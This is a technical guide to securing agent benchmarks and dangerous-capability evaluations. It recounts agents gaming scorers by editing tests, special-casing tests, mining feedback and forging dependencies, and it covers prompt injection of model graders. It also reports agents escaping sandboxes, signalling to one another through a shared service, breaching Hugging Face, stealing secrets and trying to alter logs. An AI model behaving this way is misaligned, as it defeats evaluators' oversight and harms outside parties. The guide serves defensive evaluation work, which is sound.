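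A separate judge container can give a badly wrong score if its checks have an exception, as Zhu and colleagues found during development. In one task, the integrity checks exempted a directory that the agent could write to, and the agent put a forbidden shortcut there. The agent's submission passed 82 of 84 hidden cases and scored 0.980, while the best submission that followed the intended approach scored 0.121. This was a test of the benchmark, not an official result, and the team revised or excluded the tasks affected by such problems.

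AppSci-Bench also protects against leaks through the task description. The harness gives the agent a shortened version that includes only approved fields, and it aborts the run if a scan finds forbidden material in it. An approved list is safer than a list of fields to remove, because new fields stay hidden unless someone approves them.

Before scored runs, Srivastava and colleagues searched everything visible to the agent for signs of leaked answers. The search produced 348 hits, but people who read them found no real leak. The hits came from phrases such as "ground truth", which agents also used for their own test cases. The search result is good evidence against copied answer files but weaker evidence against answers that an agent could derive.

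The search also can't show whether a model has seen the answers before. In AppSci-Bench's task on customer records, 30 of the 50 questions come from CRMArena, an earlier benchmark that publishes its answers, so a model could have seen them before the test even if the containers start in the right order.

### What an audit of ten benchmarks found

BenchJack, the auditing system that Wang, Li and colleagues built, directs a coding agent to find ways of scoring highly without doing a benchmark's tasks. They based it on eight classes of flaw, drawn from earlier cases of reward hacking:

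| Flaw class | What goes wrong | What it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scorer share an environment or even a process | Protection of the scorer from changes |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers from where it works | Secrecy of the answers |
| Code execution in the scorer | The scorer runs submitted data as code | Safe handling of submissions |
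| Prompt injection | A model grader receives submitted text as if it were instructions | Safe handling of submissions |
| Weak string matching | An answer passes because it contains the right words somewhere | Quality of the test |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scorer checks something easier than the task, or skips a check | Quality of the test |
| Trust in untrusted output | The scorer accepts a report that the agent could have written or altered | Safe handling of submissions |
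| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task doesn't require | Potentially all of these |

These classes of flaw overlap. In their results, Wang, Li and colleagues classify the main flaw in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, as trust in untrusted output, but in their examples they classify it as an isolation failure. The distinction matters little in practice, because scoring in a separate environment without relying on the agent's own reports would address both.

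BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten well-known benchmarks and produced a working exploit for each benchmark. The exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten, including Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, without solving a task. They most often relied on isolation failures and trust in untrusted output. Other flaws were more numerous, but many affected only a single task, whereas an isolation failure tended to expose the whole benchmark.

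These results show what a determined attacker could achieve, but they don't measure how often ordinary agents cheat. BenchJack could study each benchmark's source code, although its exploits could use only information and actions available to an agent during a real run. Most published scores on the nine benchmarks may therefore have been obtained without cheating, but we can't confirm this from the scores alone.

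Repairing the benchmarks was harder than finding the flaws. After one round of patches, almost all of the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack searched again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks, which already had better isolation and more predictable scoring. Further rounds brought the share below 10% on all four, and to zero on two of them. Zero means that BenchJack found no more exploits, but a different attacker might still find one.

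Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that some flaws are design choices that a patch can't undo, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same process. This is a convincing reason to separate the two from the start. But the type of flaw does not fully predict whether a patch will work. The audit listed isolation failure as one of SWE-bench Pro's main flaws, yet that benchmark was among the four that improved.

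The team also published a checklist of 30 items, six of them about isolation. Evaluators should:

- run the scoring code outside the agent's container or virtual machine
- keep reference answers and grading criteria out of the agent's file system
- make test files, scoring programs and scripts read-only
- copy the agent's work out of its environment before inspecting it
- confirm that the scoring scripts are unchanged before running them
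- use operating-system permissions to separate the agent and the scorer if they have to share an environment

The last item is a fallback. Permissions protect the scorer only until the agent gains administrator rights, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Making files read-only does not stop the agent from reading the answers in them.

### Hidden, read-only and writable tests

Programmers normally run tests while they work, so hiding all of them can make a coding task harder and less realistic. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured this trade-off with tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating. They changed the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the task description. In one version, two tests required different results from the same operation. They told agents to follow the description, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if the tests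 were wrong.

When agents could read and edit the tests, many ignored these instructions. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 50% of the time. Newer models may behave differently, but the comparison between types of test access is still useful:

| Access to the tests | Cheating on impossible tasks | Performance on the original tasks |
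|---|---|---|
| Can read and edit | GPT-5: 54%; Claude Opus 4.1: 50% | The baseline for comparison |
| Can read but not edit | Lower, especially for Claude Opus 4.1 | About as good as with editable tests |
| Hidden | Near zero | Worse |

Hiding the tests works so well partly because of the experiment's design, since an agent can hardly satisfy a contradictory test on purpose without having seen it. The near-zero rate therefore shows that hidden tests stop this kind of cheating from succeeding, but not that agents stop trying.

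Read-only tests helped most with models that cheated by editing the tests. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited tests in more than 79% of their successful cheats on the contradictory tasks. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including some that need only read access, such as writing code that recognises a particular test and returns the result needed to pass it.

Hiding the tests lowers honest scores because visible tests contain details that the description leaves out, such as the exact wording of an error message. Zhong and colleagues recommend hiding the tests or making them read-only where possible. For a score that matters, it is better to give the agent some tests to practise on and keep others for scoring, as EdgeBench does. The description then has to contain everything the hidden tests require, or capable agents will fail for lack of information.

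Letting agents end a run by reporting a faulty task can also reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents this option, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so it can't replace protecting the tests.

### What repeated scoring gives away

Each score an agent receives contains some information about the hidden answers. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions. If the scorer marks each answer right or wrong, one submission reveals the entire answer key, because the agent can reverse the answers marked wrong.

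If a test has 100 true-or-false questions and every combination of answers is equally likely, the answer key contains 100 bits of information. A scorer that returns only the number of correct answers has 101 possible replies, so each reply carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7, bits. An agent that knows nothing about the subject would therefore need at least 16 replies to be certain of the key. If the scorer returns only pass or fail, each reply carries at most one bit, and the agent would need at least 100.

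A scorer that returns the size of numerical errors can reveal the answers quickly. If the hidden value is 7 and the agent submits 0, the scorer returns an error of 7. One more guess shows whether the value is 7 or −7. In an EdgeBench task on predicting fluid flow, the scorer returned the size of the error for each case. During development, an agent used more than 400 submissions to reconstruct the hidden values and scored a perfect 1.000 with a table of answers. The best submission based on physics scored 0.165.

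Repeated scoring also rewards luck. Zhu and colleagues describe an agent that played the computer game NetHack, where results vary greatly between attempts. Over 311 submissions, its average score was 484 and its best was 1,501. If evaluators report the best score, an agent can improve its result just by submitting more often.

A scorer that reuses the same random conditions can give a misleadingly high score. In an EdgeBench task on simulated walking, one run scored 301.5 on the scorer's fixed starting conditions but averaged about 12 over 100 other attempts.

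More feedback can also encourage cheating directly, since an agent whose legitimate attempts have failed may try something else. In ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%.

Zhu and colleagues responded by limiting the number of submissions, imposing waiting periods, returning less detailed feedback and testing under several hidden random conditions. A waiting period slows an agent down, but only a submission limit caps the number of replies it can collect. The limit has to cover every run that can share information. If 1,000 agents can exchange messages and each may submit ten times, together they can collect 10,000 replies.

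Evaluators can reduce the remaining leakage by keeping a final set of cases on which the agent gets no feedback. The agent chooses its best work using the ordinary scores, and the evaluators report how that work scores on the final set. To let researchers track the agent's progress, EdgeBench also scores its work at regular intervals without showing it the results.

### When a model does the grading

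A model grader has to read the agent's submission, so the submission can include instructions about what score to give. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, put the agent's answer into the grader's prompt with nothing separating it from the grading instructions. Wang, Li and colleagues generally rated such flaws as less severe than direct isolation failures, partly because their effect depends on the grading model. But if a benchmark relies entirely on a model grader, no other check can catch a manipulated score.

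The same team's checklist advises evaluators to mark clearly where the submission begins and ends, and to remove or neutralise text that looks like instructions. The grader should give its verdict in a fixed format. Evaluators should also give it specific claims or actions to judge instead of the agent's full transcript, and compare its scores with rule-based checks where they can. Markers and filters make manipulation harder, but a language model has no firm boundary between the text it reads and the instructions it follows. Rule-based checks offer stronger protection because they don't follow instructions in the submission.

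AppSci-Bench shows how much a score can depend on model graders. They determine none of the score on two of its seven tasks, all of it on the task about customer records, and about 43% on average across the seven. A program could do some of this grading, since many questions about customer records have a single correct value, such as a state code. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their model graders introduce noise they have not yet measured.

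A programmatic check isn't necessarily safer than a model grader if it relies on the agent's account of its own work. In AppSci-Bench's slide-making task, one programmatic check with more than a tenth of the task's weight reads the submitted product's own description of the slides, so a false description could pass. Most of the model graders on the same task read text extracted from the slide file, which is better evidence.

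The grader needs the same isolation as any other scorer. It should run outside the sandbox with its own access key, and the agent should not be able to choose the grader's model or see the grader's instructions. If the agent can submit repeatedly, the grader's written explanations should stay hidden too, because they can reveal the grading criteria much faster than a numeric score can.

### Keeping tests secret from the model's developer

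A hosted model exposes the test questions to its developer, and a hosted grader may expose the answers as well. Evaluators can keep the answers secret by grading with a program or with an open-weight model they run themselves. The questions are harder to protect because the model being tested has to read them.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, keeps two unpublished sets of puzzles. It uses the semi-private set to test hosted models, so those puzzles pass through the developers' servers. It reserves the fully private set for competition entries that run offline on machines the entrants don't control. The fully private set is much better protected, but a model that is available only through its developer's servers can't be tested on it. Scores on the semi-private set therefore cover more of the leading models but depend on developers keeping their promises about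 how they handle the data.

Trusted hardware could reduce that dependence. Some processors can keep a program's memory encrypted so that the computer's operator can't easily read it. They can also produce a signed statement identifying the running program. An evaluator could check this statement before sending the questions, and the developer could load the model without revealing its weights to the evaluator.

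Both sides would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. They would also have to inspect the program, because a signature shows which program is running but not whether it secretly stores the questions. In an agent evaluation, the sandbox, the tools and any hosted grader also handle the questions, so they would need similar protection.

Until such a system is practical, evaluators can use public or semi-private tasks for routine comparisons and save unseen ones for decisions where a false score would do the most harm. Once they have run a test on a hosted model, they should plan to replace the questions.

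## Checking that the isolation holds before, during and after a run

Anthropic and Irregular believed that their cyber environments were offline, and OpenAI believed that its runs had no access to one another. A simple test could have corrected either belief. Evaluators can test the boundaries before the first run, watch for breaches while the agents work, and keep enough evidence for an outsider to examine later.

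### Five acceptance tests

Evaluators should run these tests on the same images, machines and settings that they will use for the scored runs:

1. Try to connect to outside addresses from the sandbox and from every service it can reach. Every attempt must fail, apart from any destination the evaluators have deliberately allowed.
2. Plant a file beside the hidden tests and try to read it from the sandbox. The attempt must fail, and the agent must still be able to work.
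3. Score an agent that does nothing. It must get zero.
4. Score the reference solution. It must pass.
5. Leave traces in one run and search for them from another. The search must find nothing.

The connection test protects outsiders, so it must come first and finish before any agent starts. Its result is easy to misread. E2B's *Internet access*, the documentation of a commercial sandbox service, explains that the service's firewall accepts every connection before checking the destination, so a program in the sandbox may report an open connection when nothing has reached the other end. In some of METR's sandboxes, a scan shows every port as open for a similar reason. The test should therefore request something that only the real destination could send, such as a known web page.

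A mistyped address fails on any network, so it can make an environment look isolated when it isn't. Evaluators should therefore run the same commands on a machine with internet access, where they must succeed. The test should cover web requests, direct connections to IP addresses, and name lookups. To test lookups, evaluators can look up a new name under a domain they own and check whether the request reaches their name server.

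Connection tests are better run from the machine that hosts a service than sent through the service itself. After OpenAI rebuilt its package service on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, according to OpenAI's timeline. About 35 hours later, agents reached the internet through the same service by another route. A test run from the service's own machine would presumably have shown that the machine could reach the internet.

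To plant a file for the invoice repair task, the evaluators could save a random string in the folder with the hidden tests and then search the sandbox for it. The search would also find nothing if the container had failed to start, so they need to see an agent complete ordinary work in the same container.

Running a do-nothing agent reveals scorers that pass agents too easily. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) adds a second agent that states the required answers without doing the work behind them, and this agent must also fail. In a few tasks the right decision is to change nothing, so a do-nothing agent should pass. Evaluators should list those tasks separately, because their results don't distinguish a good agent from an idle one.

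The reference solution has to go through the same copying and scoring steps as an agent's work, because a pass in the builder's own container doesn't show that the harness copies the right files. Chen also submits correct answers in another accepted form, such as a total of "1200.00" where the scorer expects "1200".

To check that runs are separate, one run should write a unique marker everywhere it can, including shared folders, caches, the package service, and the names of files and folders. OpenAI's agents left messages in ordinary files in May, then used directory names instead in July. According to OpenAI, an agent first wrote an arbitrary file to the package service on 20 April, more than eleven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A marker test at any time in between would probably have revealed the channel.

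Evaluators should repeat the search after the first run ends, because what agents leave behind can also be dangerous. On 19 July, agents built on a different OpenAI model regained administrator access using key material that earlier agents had left in the package service's cache.

Once all five tests pass, METR recommends one small run before scaling up, since its platform detects many configuration errors only when a run starts. Evaluators should then repeat the tests after every change to the environment or the surrounding network. OpenAI warns that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks.

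### Claiming only what the tests covered

DreamBench-SWE tests whether coding agents remember what they learned in earlier sessions. In a typical task, a reviewer asks for an arbitrary marker in one session, and the agent passes a later session only if it reproduces that marker exactly. An agent that could read the benchmark's files would pass without remembering anything.

*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) reports that an audit found agents in the first run could read outside their working folders. A second model, which maintained the agents' memories between sessions, could also reach the hidden tests and reference solutions. Singh stopped using those results as evidence, moved both models into containers and ran the benchmark again.

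The new containers passed all three acceptance tests. The agent's container could not see the benchmark's code, hidden tests, reference solutions or session records. Neither model could read a planted file, and both still worked. If the harness can't isolate a run, it records a failure instead of continuing without protection.

The container had an ordinary network connection because the agent program ran inside it and had to call a hosted model. The only restriction on using the connection for anything else was an instruction in the prompt. Singh therefore claims that the files were isolated but states that the network was not.

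This is a good model for other evaluators because readers can see which doubts remain. The published benchmark package, for example, includes the session records that Singh kept out of the containers, so an agent in a repeat run might be able to download them.

The results are decent evidence that the open network didn't inflate the original run's scores. Agents without any memory passed 21 of 180 attempts, and 18 of those passes came from two groups of tasks that turned out not to need memory. On the remaining tasks they passed 3 of 162 attempts, or about 2%. If agents had often found answers online, those without memory should have done much better. The results don't show what else the agents could have reached.

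### Testing the scorer with deliberate faults

A do-nothing agent and a reference solution test whether the scorer gives the right verdict. They can miss a scorer that gives the right verdict but disturbs the thing it is grading. Chen therefore adds five invariants, properties that must hold for every task:

| What must hold | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Scoring doesn't change the state it grades | Compare the files or database before and after scoring |
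| Scoring twice gives the same verdict and leaves the same state | Score one finished run twice |
| The order of scoring doesn't matter | Score the same runs in two different orders |
| A scorer that fails partway restores the state and reports the error | Force an error in the middle of scoring |
| A finished run keeps the state the agent left, with no actions added | Compare the state and action log before and after the run closes |

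Chen tested the five invariants and three known-answer checks on 21 deliberately faulty versions of scorers. The faults fell into seven classes, including always awarding a pass, ignoring the database, and letting earlier runs affect the verdict. Chen applied each faulty version to the retail and airline parts of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers by changing records in a database, and to a small artificial domain.

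That made 63 combinations. In six of them, Chen's probes could not distinguish the faulty scorer from the original. The checks caught 54 of the other 57 (95%) and raised no false alarms on correct scorers. The do-nothing check was the most useful, catching 15 that no other check caught.

All three misses were the same fault, a scorer that suppresses its own errors, once on each target. The forced-error test checks whether an error appears, and when none did, it recorded the case as "not applicable". Evaluators should investigate "not applicable" results before counting them as harmless. Chen also wrote all the faults, so the 95% does not estimate what share of unknown faults the checks would find.

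The fault that prompted this work was in τ-bench's scoring function. The function works out the correct final state by resetting the database and running the reference solution, but it never restores the state the agent left. It still returns a correct verdict, and τ-bench's own harness is unaffected because it doesn't read the database again. Chen's harness read the database after the session had ended, so it graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work.

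Across 4,320 runs, the harness had recorded 4,194 correct databases, but the true number was 2,883. After Chen also applied the scorer's check on the agents' replies, the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents' rates fell by between 24 and 34 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third, although its original lead had been too small to be meaningful.

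No agent had cheated, so looking for cheating would not have revealed the fault. Two tests in the table would have exposed it without a model call or a human reviewer: scoring a finished run twice, and comparing the state before and after the run closes. Chen suggests running both automatically whenever the harness changes.

Chen could not repeat the original runs because the hosted models might have changed, so he or she instead replayed every recorded tool call against a clean database. All 33,402 tool outputs matched the originals exactly, which is strong evidence that the corrected scores are right. The method did not work on a second benchmark, where an outside program could not reconstruct the correct final state. The invariants also don't test whether an agent can attack the scorer. Testing that requires an adversarial search like BenchJack's.

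### Monitoring, and when to stop

Acceptance tests can't find every flaw that a capable agent might, so someone also has to watch the runs and be ready to end them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert more than three weeks before the company stopped the evaluation for good.

| Date | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
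| 4–6 July | The agents' activity brought down the package service | Staff found that agents had administrator access, then rebuilt the service and closed the known routes |
| 7 July | No new breach reported | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet through a different flaw | Not detected |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Not detected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of the package service's accounts | Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

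The tool worked on 27 June. The responders even realized that agents were using the package service as a message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run. According to OpenAI, during the repairs in July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. So the failure in June lay in the decision not to stop the run and in not passing on what the responders had learned.

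OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule under which the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Separately, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors surface a problem. It is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC. The rule would have paused the runs by 13:03, even allowing half an hour to notify staff and another half hour to investigate. At 14:43, agents used stolen login details to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud storage. About an hour later, they took over a host computer. Staff didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37.

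It is less certain that the rule would have required a pause on 27 June. The activity was real, so nobody could have dismissed the alert as false, but the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and a network scan during a hacking test might not have qualified. OpenAI also describes the rule as part of its system for monitoring models' written reasoning, whereas both alerts came from ordinary security tools. Evaluators who copy the rule should apply it to alerts from every source and treat any sign of activity outside the sandbox as severe.

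OpenAI says that its current monitoring of reasoning would have paged staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the estimate after learning what to look for.

Evaluators also need a condition for restarting after a pause, since closing the known routes was not enough in July. Before restarting, they should repeat the acceptance tests and establish how the agent got as far as it did. If they can't explain it, they should keep the affected service disconnected.

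Evaluators should also rehearse stopping a run. METR's platform has one command that ends a run gracefully and another that tears it down immediately. In an emergency, it is usually best to cut the network first, then halt the sandbox and preserve its disk as evidence. A rehearsal will show how long this takes and whether it also stops background programs.

During a run, a program can repeat the connection test every few minutes. Evaluators can also plant fake login details that no legitimate run would use and set an alert for any attempt to use them. OpenAI is adding both kinds of check.

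Monitoring records should stay outside the sandbox. OpenAI found that some agents tried to erase or alter their message logs, although none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used. Even a protected log may be incomplete. METR warns that its log of web requests can lose records, so a missing entry doesn't prove that an agent made no request.

### Why a random sample of transcripts finds little

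After a large evaluation, it is tempting to read a random selection of transcripts and conclude that all is well. But serious incidents are rare enough for such a sample to miss them nearly every time. Anthropic's first review found 6 affected runs among 141,006. If *N* runs include *k* affected ones and reviewers read *n* at random, their chance of seeing at least one is approximately:

1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

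For a sample of 1,000, this gives 1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶, or about 4%. Reviewers would need to read roughly 15,400 transcripts for a 50% chance and 55,400 for a 95% chance. These figures are also correct only if reviewers recognise every incident they read, which is optimistic when an attack on a real company looks much like the exercise.

Reviewers are more likely to find failures if they sample from each environment separately, because failures cluster. Four of the six runs involved the same real company, and all six took place in environments that were wrongly online. Suppose one faulty environment accounts for 100 of the 141,006 runs. A random sample of 1,000 runs has only about a 51% chance of including any of those 100, while a sample that takes a few runs from every environment is certain to include some.

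The reviewers should then ask whether the agent could have reached the internet, even if it did no harm in the run they are reading. One successful connection to an outside site shows that the environment was not isolated, and they can then read all its other runs. A connection test would answer the same question with less work, but only if the environment still exists unchanged.

Within an environment, reviewers should read more of the long runs and the runs on unsolved tasks, because OpenAI's agents were more likely to misbehave in those.

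This approach can still miss a single agent that behaves badly in an otherwise sound environment, as in AISI's tests, where one agent accounted for most of the harmful actions. To find such cases, evaluators need a program or model that scans every transcript and passes suspicious ones to a person. Scanners can miss bad behavior and also flag harmless text. Singh's scanner flagged phrases that the agents had seen legitimately in their tasks or memories, and closer inspection found no sign that any agent had read a hidden file.

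### What record a run should leave

An outsider can't inspect a sandbox that no longer exists, so the evaluators have to record what the agent could reach, what they tested, and how they arrived at the score.

| What to keep | What an outsider can judge from it |
|---|---|
| Digests of the sandbox and scoring images | Whether a repeat uses the same files |
| A list of shared folders and who could write to them | Whether answers or other runs were within reach |
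| Network rules for each phase, each service and any hosted tools | Where the agent could send and receive data |
| Acceptance tests, with their commands, output and dates | Which boundaries were tested and which were only configured |
| Model version, harness version, time limits and active safeguards | Whether two scores are comparable |
| Every tool call and output, with the final files | Whether the score survives a replay |
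| Alerts, pauses and changes during the run | Whether the boundaries stayed the same throughout |

DreamBench-SWE covers much of this list. Singh published the image digest, the exact shared folders, the network policy and the full output of the acceptance tests. A hosted model can change without changing its name, so the record should also include the date of each run.

Network rules need particular care because they can change between phases. Harbor, a framework for running agent evaluations, lets task authors set separate rules for the agent and the scorer in one file. In the example in Harbor's *Network Policy*, the agent may contact two named sites and the scorer may contact none, but the environment's default is open access. The agent's rule doesn't apply while the agent is being set up, so the internet is presumably available then. A record that quoted only the agent's rule would omit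 this earlier access.

The settings in a task file may also differ from the rules in force. On some METR deployments, the sandbox's own list of permitted sites is empty because a separate proxy holds the real list. An outsider who saw only the empty list would wrongly conclude that the agent had no internet access. Evaluators should save the rules from the running system along with the task file.

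Gaps in the record should affect how evaluators report the score. Chen describes an audit method by Gao and Zhou that labels each run as a supported pass, a supported fail or unknown. Suppose 200 runs include 120 supported passes, 70 supported fails and 10 unknowns. The score then lies between 60% (120/200) and 65% (130/200). When Gao and Zhou audited 300 stored runs from a later version of τ-bench, they found one that lacked evidence of the final state and 24 in which the score did not match the recorded actions.

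## What isolation costs in measured capability, time and money

Closing the network takes away documentation, tools and packages that an agent would have in ordinary use, so its score may fall below its real ability. Removing access to published answers can also lower the score, because the agent can no longer cheat. Evaluators need to know how much of the drop comes from each cause. Containment also takes staff time and computing, and it delays the evaluation.

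### What a low score can rule out

Lost capability matters most when evaluators want to show that a model can't do something dangerous. If an agent without internet access breaks into a simulated company network, the result is still valid, because an attacker with internet access would probably do at least as well. If the agent fails, it might have succeeded with a tool it couldn't download, so the failure is weaker evidence that the model is safe than a success would be that it is dangerous.

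Evaluators can narrow this gap by listing what a real attacker would have and supplying as much of it as possible. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, warn that an agent may fail for reasons unrelated to its skill if it lacks permission to install what a legitimate build needs. They also found that giving an agent instructions for building and testing a program raised its rate of stopping known crashes by about 20% in C and C++, but by much less in Go and Rust, where projects are built in more uniform ways. Evaluators can therefore put some of what an agent would look up online into the task description.

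Even in a well-stocked offline environment, an agent's score is only a lower bound on what it could do. A developer who wants to rule out a dangerous capability should leave a margin between that score and the level that would cause concern.

### What happens to scores offline

In July 2025, OpenAI changed SWE-Lancer, its benchmark of more than 1,400 freelance programming jobs, to run without an internet connection. Miserendino, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark*, describe the connection as a primary source of variability in model performance. Their announcement supports the case for consistency, but it gives no scores from before and after the change, so it does not show how much capability the offline version misses.

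In newer studies of coding agents, most of the measured loss from isolation appears to come from preventing cheating. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of a 731-task benchmark, a frontier model with web access copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks but failed the other 114, a loss of about 16 percentage points across the benchmark. This is far more than the half-point loss estimated from the 2025 study of search systems.

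Models differ widely in how often they use an open network to download a task's source repository or published fix. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Claude Opus 5 downloaded the source repository in only 25 of its 642 runs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) report that DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71% of early runs. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all network access except the connection to the model.

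The problem also occurs outside program repair. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of how well agents write software documentation, reports that 31% of runs in an earlier version of the test retrieved the original change on which the task was based. Another 6% copied other agents' work because the agents shared a host computer. A closed network would have prevented the retrieval but not the copying between agents.

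Closing the network can also lead agents to cheat in new ways. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, some agents that could not download a dependency forged one. The forgeries passed when the scorer ran in the agent's own sandbox but failed when it ran in a clean container.

Web access also helps models in ways that don't involve cheating. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its o3 model did better on tests of factual accuracy when it could browse. But an agent may not need full access to benefit. *EverydayBench* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 25 everyday online tasks, once with web search only and once with a browser it could operate. Both runs passed 8 tasks (32%). With so few tasks, each pass rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

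### Separating lost capability from lost cheating

The two effects are especially hard to separate in cybersecurity, because a competent human also starts by searching. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) compared a security agent with and without an added search tool on 180 challenges from past hacking competitions. With the tool, the success rate across three models rose from 12.59% to 24.07%.

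Those percentages correspond to 68 and 130 successes in 540 combinations of model and challenge, a gain of 62. The logs of the searching agent contained 71 attempts to cheat, 63 by copying a flag and 8 by following a published solution. Cheating could therefore account for the whole gain, but some of the attempts may have failed or involved challenges that the agent could have solved anyway. The models are old (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash), so the size of the gain is weak evidence about current ones.

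Lee and colleagues enter agents in live competitions, whose challenges are new, so a search can turn up techniques but not a solution, at least until a competitor posts one. All the agents share one team account, and a relay forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge, which limits the effect on human competitors. The agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% of the old ones. This difference does not measure cheating, because the live challenges may have been harder.

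To measure both losses, evaluators can run the same agent with and without web access on two sets of tasks, one with published answers and one without. Suppose the results are:

| Tasks | Open network | Closed network | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers published | 70% | 52% | 18 points |
| Answers never published | 60% | 54% | 6 points |

On the unpublished tasks, the agent has no answers to find, so the 6 points are lost capability. If honest searching helps equally on both sets, the remaining 12 points on the published tasks came from cheating. To make that assumption plausible, the evaluators should match the sets by subject and difficulty and give the agent the same limits in all four conditions.

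The design needs many tasks. With 200 tasks in each set and one run per task, the standard error of the 12-point estimate could be as high as 7 points. Running the same tasks with the network open and closed should reduce the standard error, because an easy task tends to be easy in both conditions.

A cheaper method is to read the successful runs, find those that copied a solution, and repeat them with the source blocked, as Dan and colleagues did. But some repeated runs will fail by chance. When Liu and Han ran agents twice on 45 hard tasks with nothing changed, 13% of the outcomes typically differed. Evaluators should also repeat some runs that copied nothing, to see how many fail the second time.

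Dan and colleagues report that in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, another revision of the same benchmark, blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. Chance alone would make these numbers about equal, so it explains little of the loss. But the revision blocked code-hosting sites entirely, so some of the 186 may have been legitimate passes that needed something from those sites.

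### How computing limits change a score

An agent with every package it needs can still fail because its container runs out of memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of processor capacity and memory for each task. Anthropic kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same and tried six limits, from exactly the recommended amount to no limit at all:

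| Limit | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear change |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points above baseline |

At the strictest setting, the system killed any container that exceeded its limit, even for a moment. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount prevented most of these crashes but barely changed the success rate, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway.

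Beyond that point, the extra resources made the tasks easier. Errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than 2 points of the gain would remain unexplained. Anthropic attributes this remainder to agents being able to use heavier methods, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive tests.

In one statistics task, some models installed the usual Python data packages and ran out of memory before writing any code. Other models wrote the mathematics themselves and used far less memory. A hermetic environment with those packages already in the image would probably have avoided this failure, and might have changed which models did best.

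The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic advises readers to distrust differences of less than 3 points between models unless the set-ups are documented and match. It recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system kills the container. The two should be close enough that the score is the same at both. Terminal-Bench 4.0 followed this method and also gave every task eight hours, so that frontier models rarely or never run out of time.

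Stronger sandboxes can reintroduce the problem. In one kind of microVM that METR's Hawk platform uses, a container cannot exceed its memory and processor limits even briefly, much like the strictest setting in Anthropic's study. Evaluators who move a test from ordinary containers to these microVMs should first give it more memory and rerun a few tasks in both environments.

Isolation can also use up an agent's time. Another microVM setting on Hawk records each program before letting it start. In METR's measurements on half a processor, a loop could start about 35 programs a second with this setting and about 410 without it. At those rates, a build that starts 10,000 programs in sequence would take nearly five minutes instead of less than half a minute. Work that runs in parallel slows down much less. If evaluators keep the old time limit after such a change, they may underestimate the agent's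 ability because the sandbox is slow.

### What stops working under strict isolation

Hawk's `strict` level refuses several functions that an evaluation may need. Each exception restores the function at the price of some protection:

| What `strict` refuses | The exception | What it restores | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and page fetching by the model's provider, where Hawk's operator has enabled the restriction | `allow_server_side_tools: true` | The provider's own web tools, for every task in the evaluation | Control over the web, because the provider's servers can reach any site |
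| Graphics processors | `allow_gpu: true` | Tasks such as training a model | The separate kernel for the container that uses the processor; the task's other containers keep theirs |
| Ports other than 80 and 443 on a named site | A numeric address and port on one type of microVM, or the `standard` level | Services such as an outside database | With the first option, the ability to list sites by name; with `standard`, usually the hardened sandbox |
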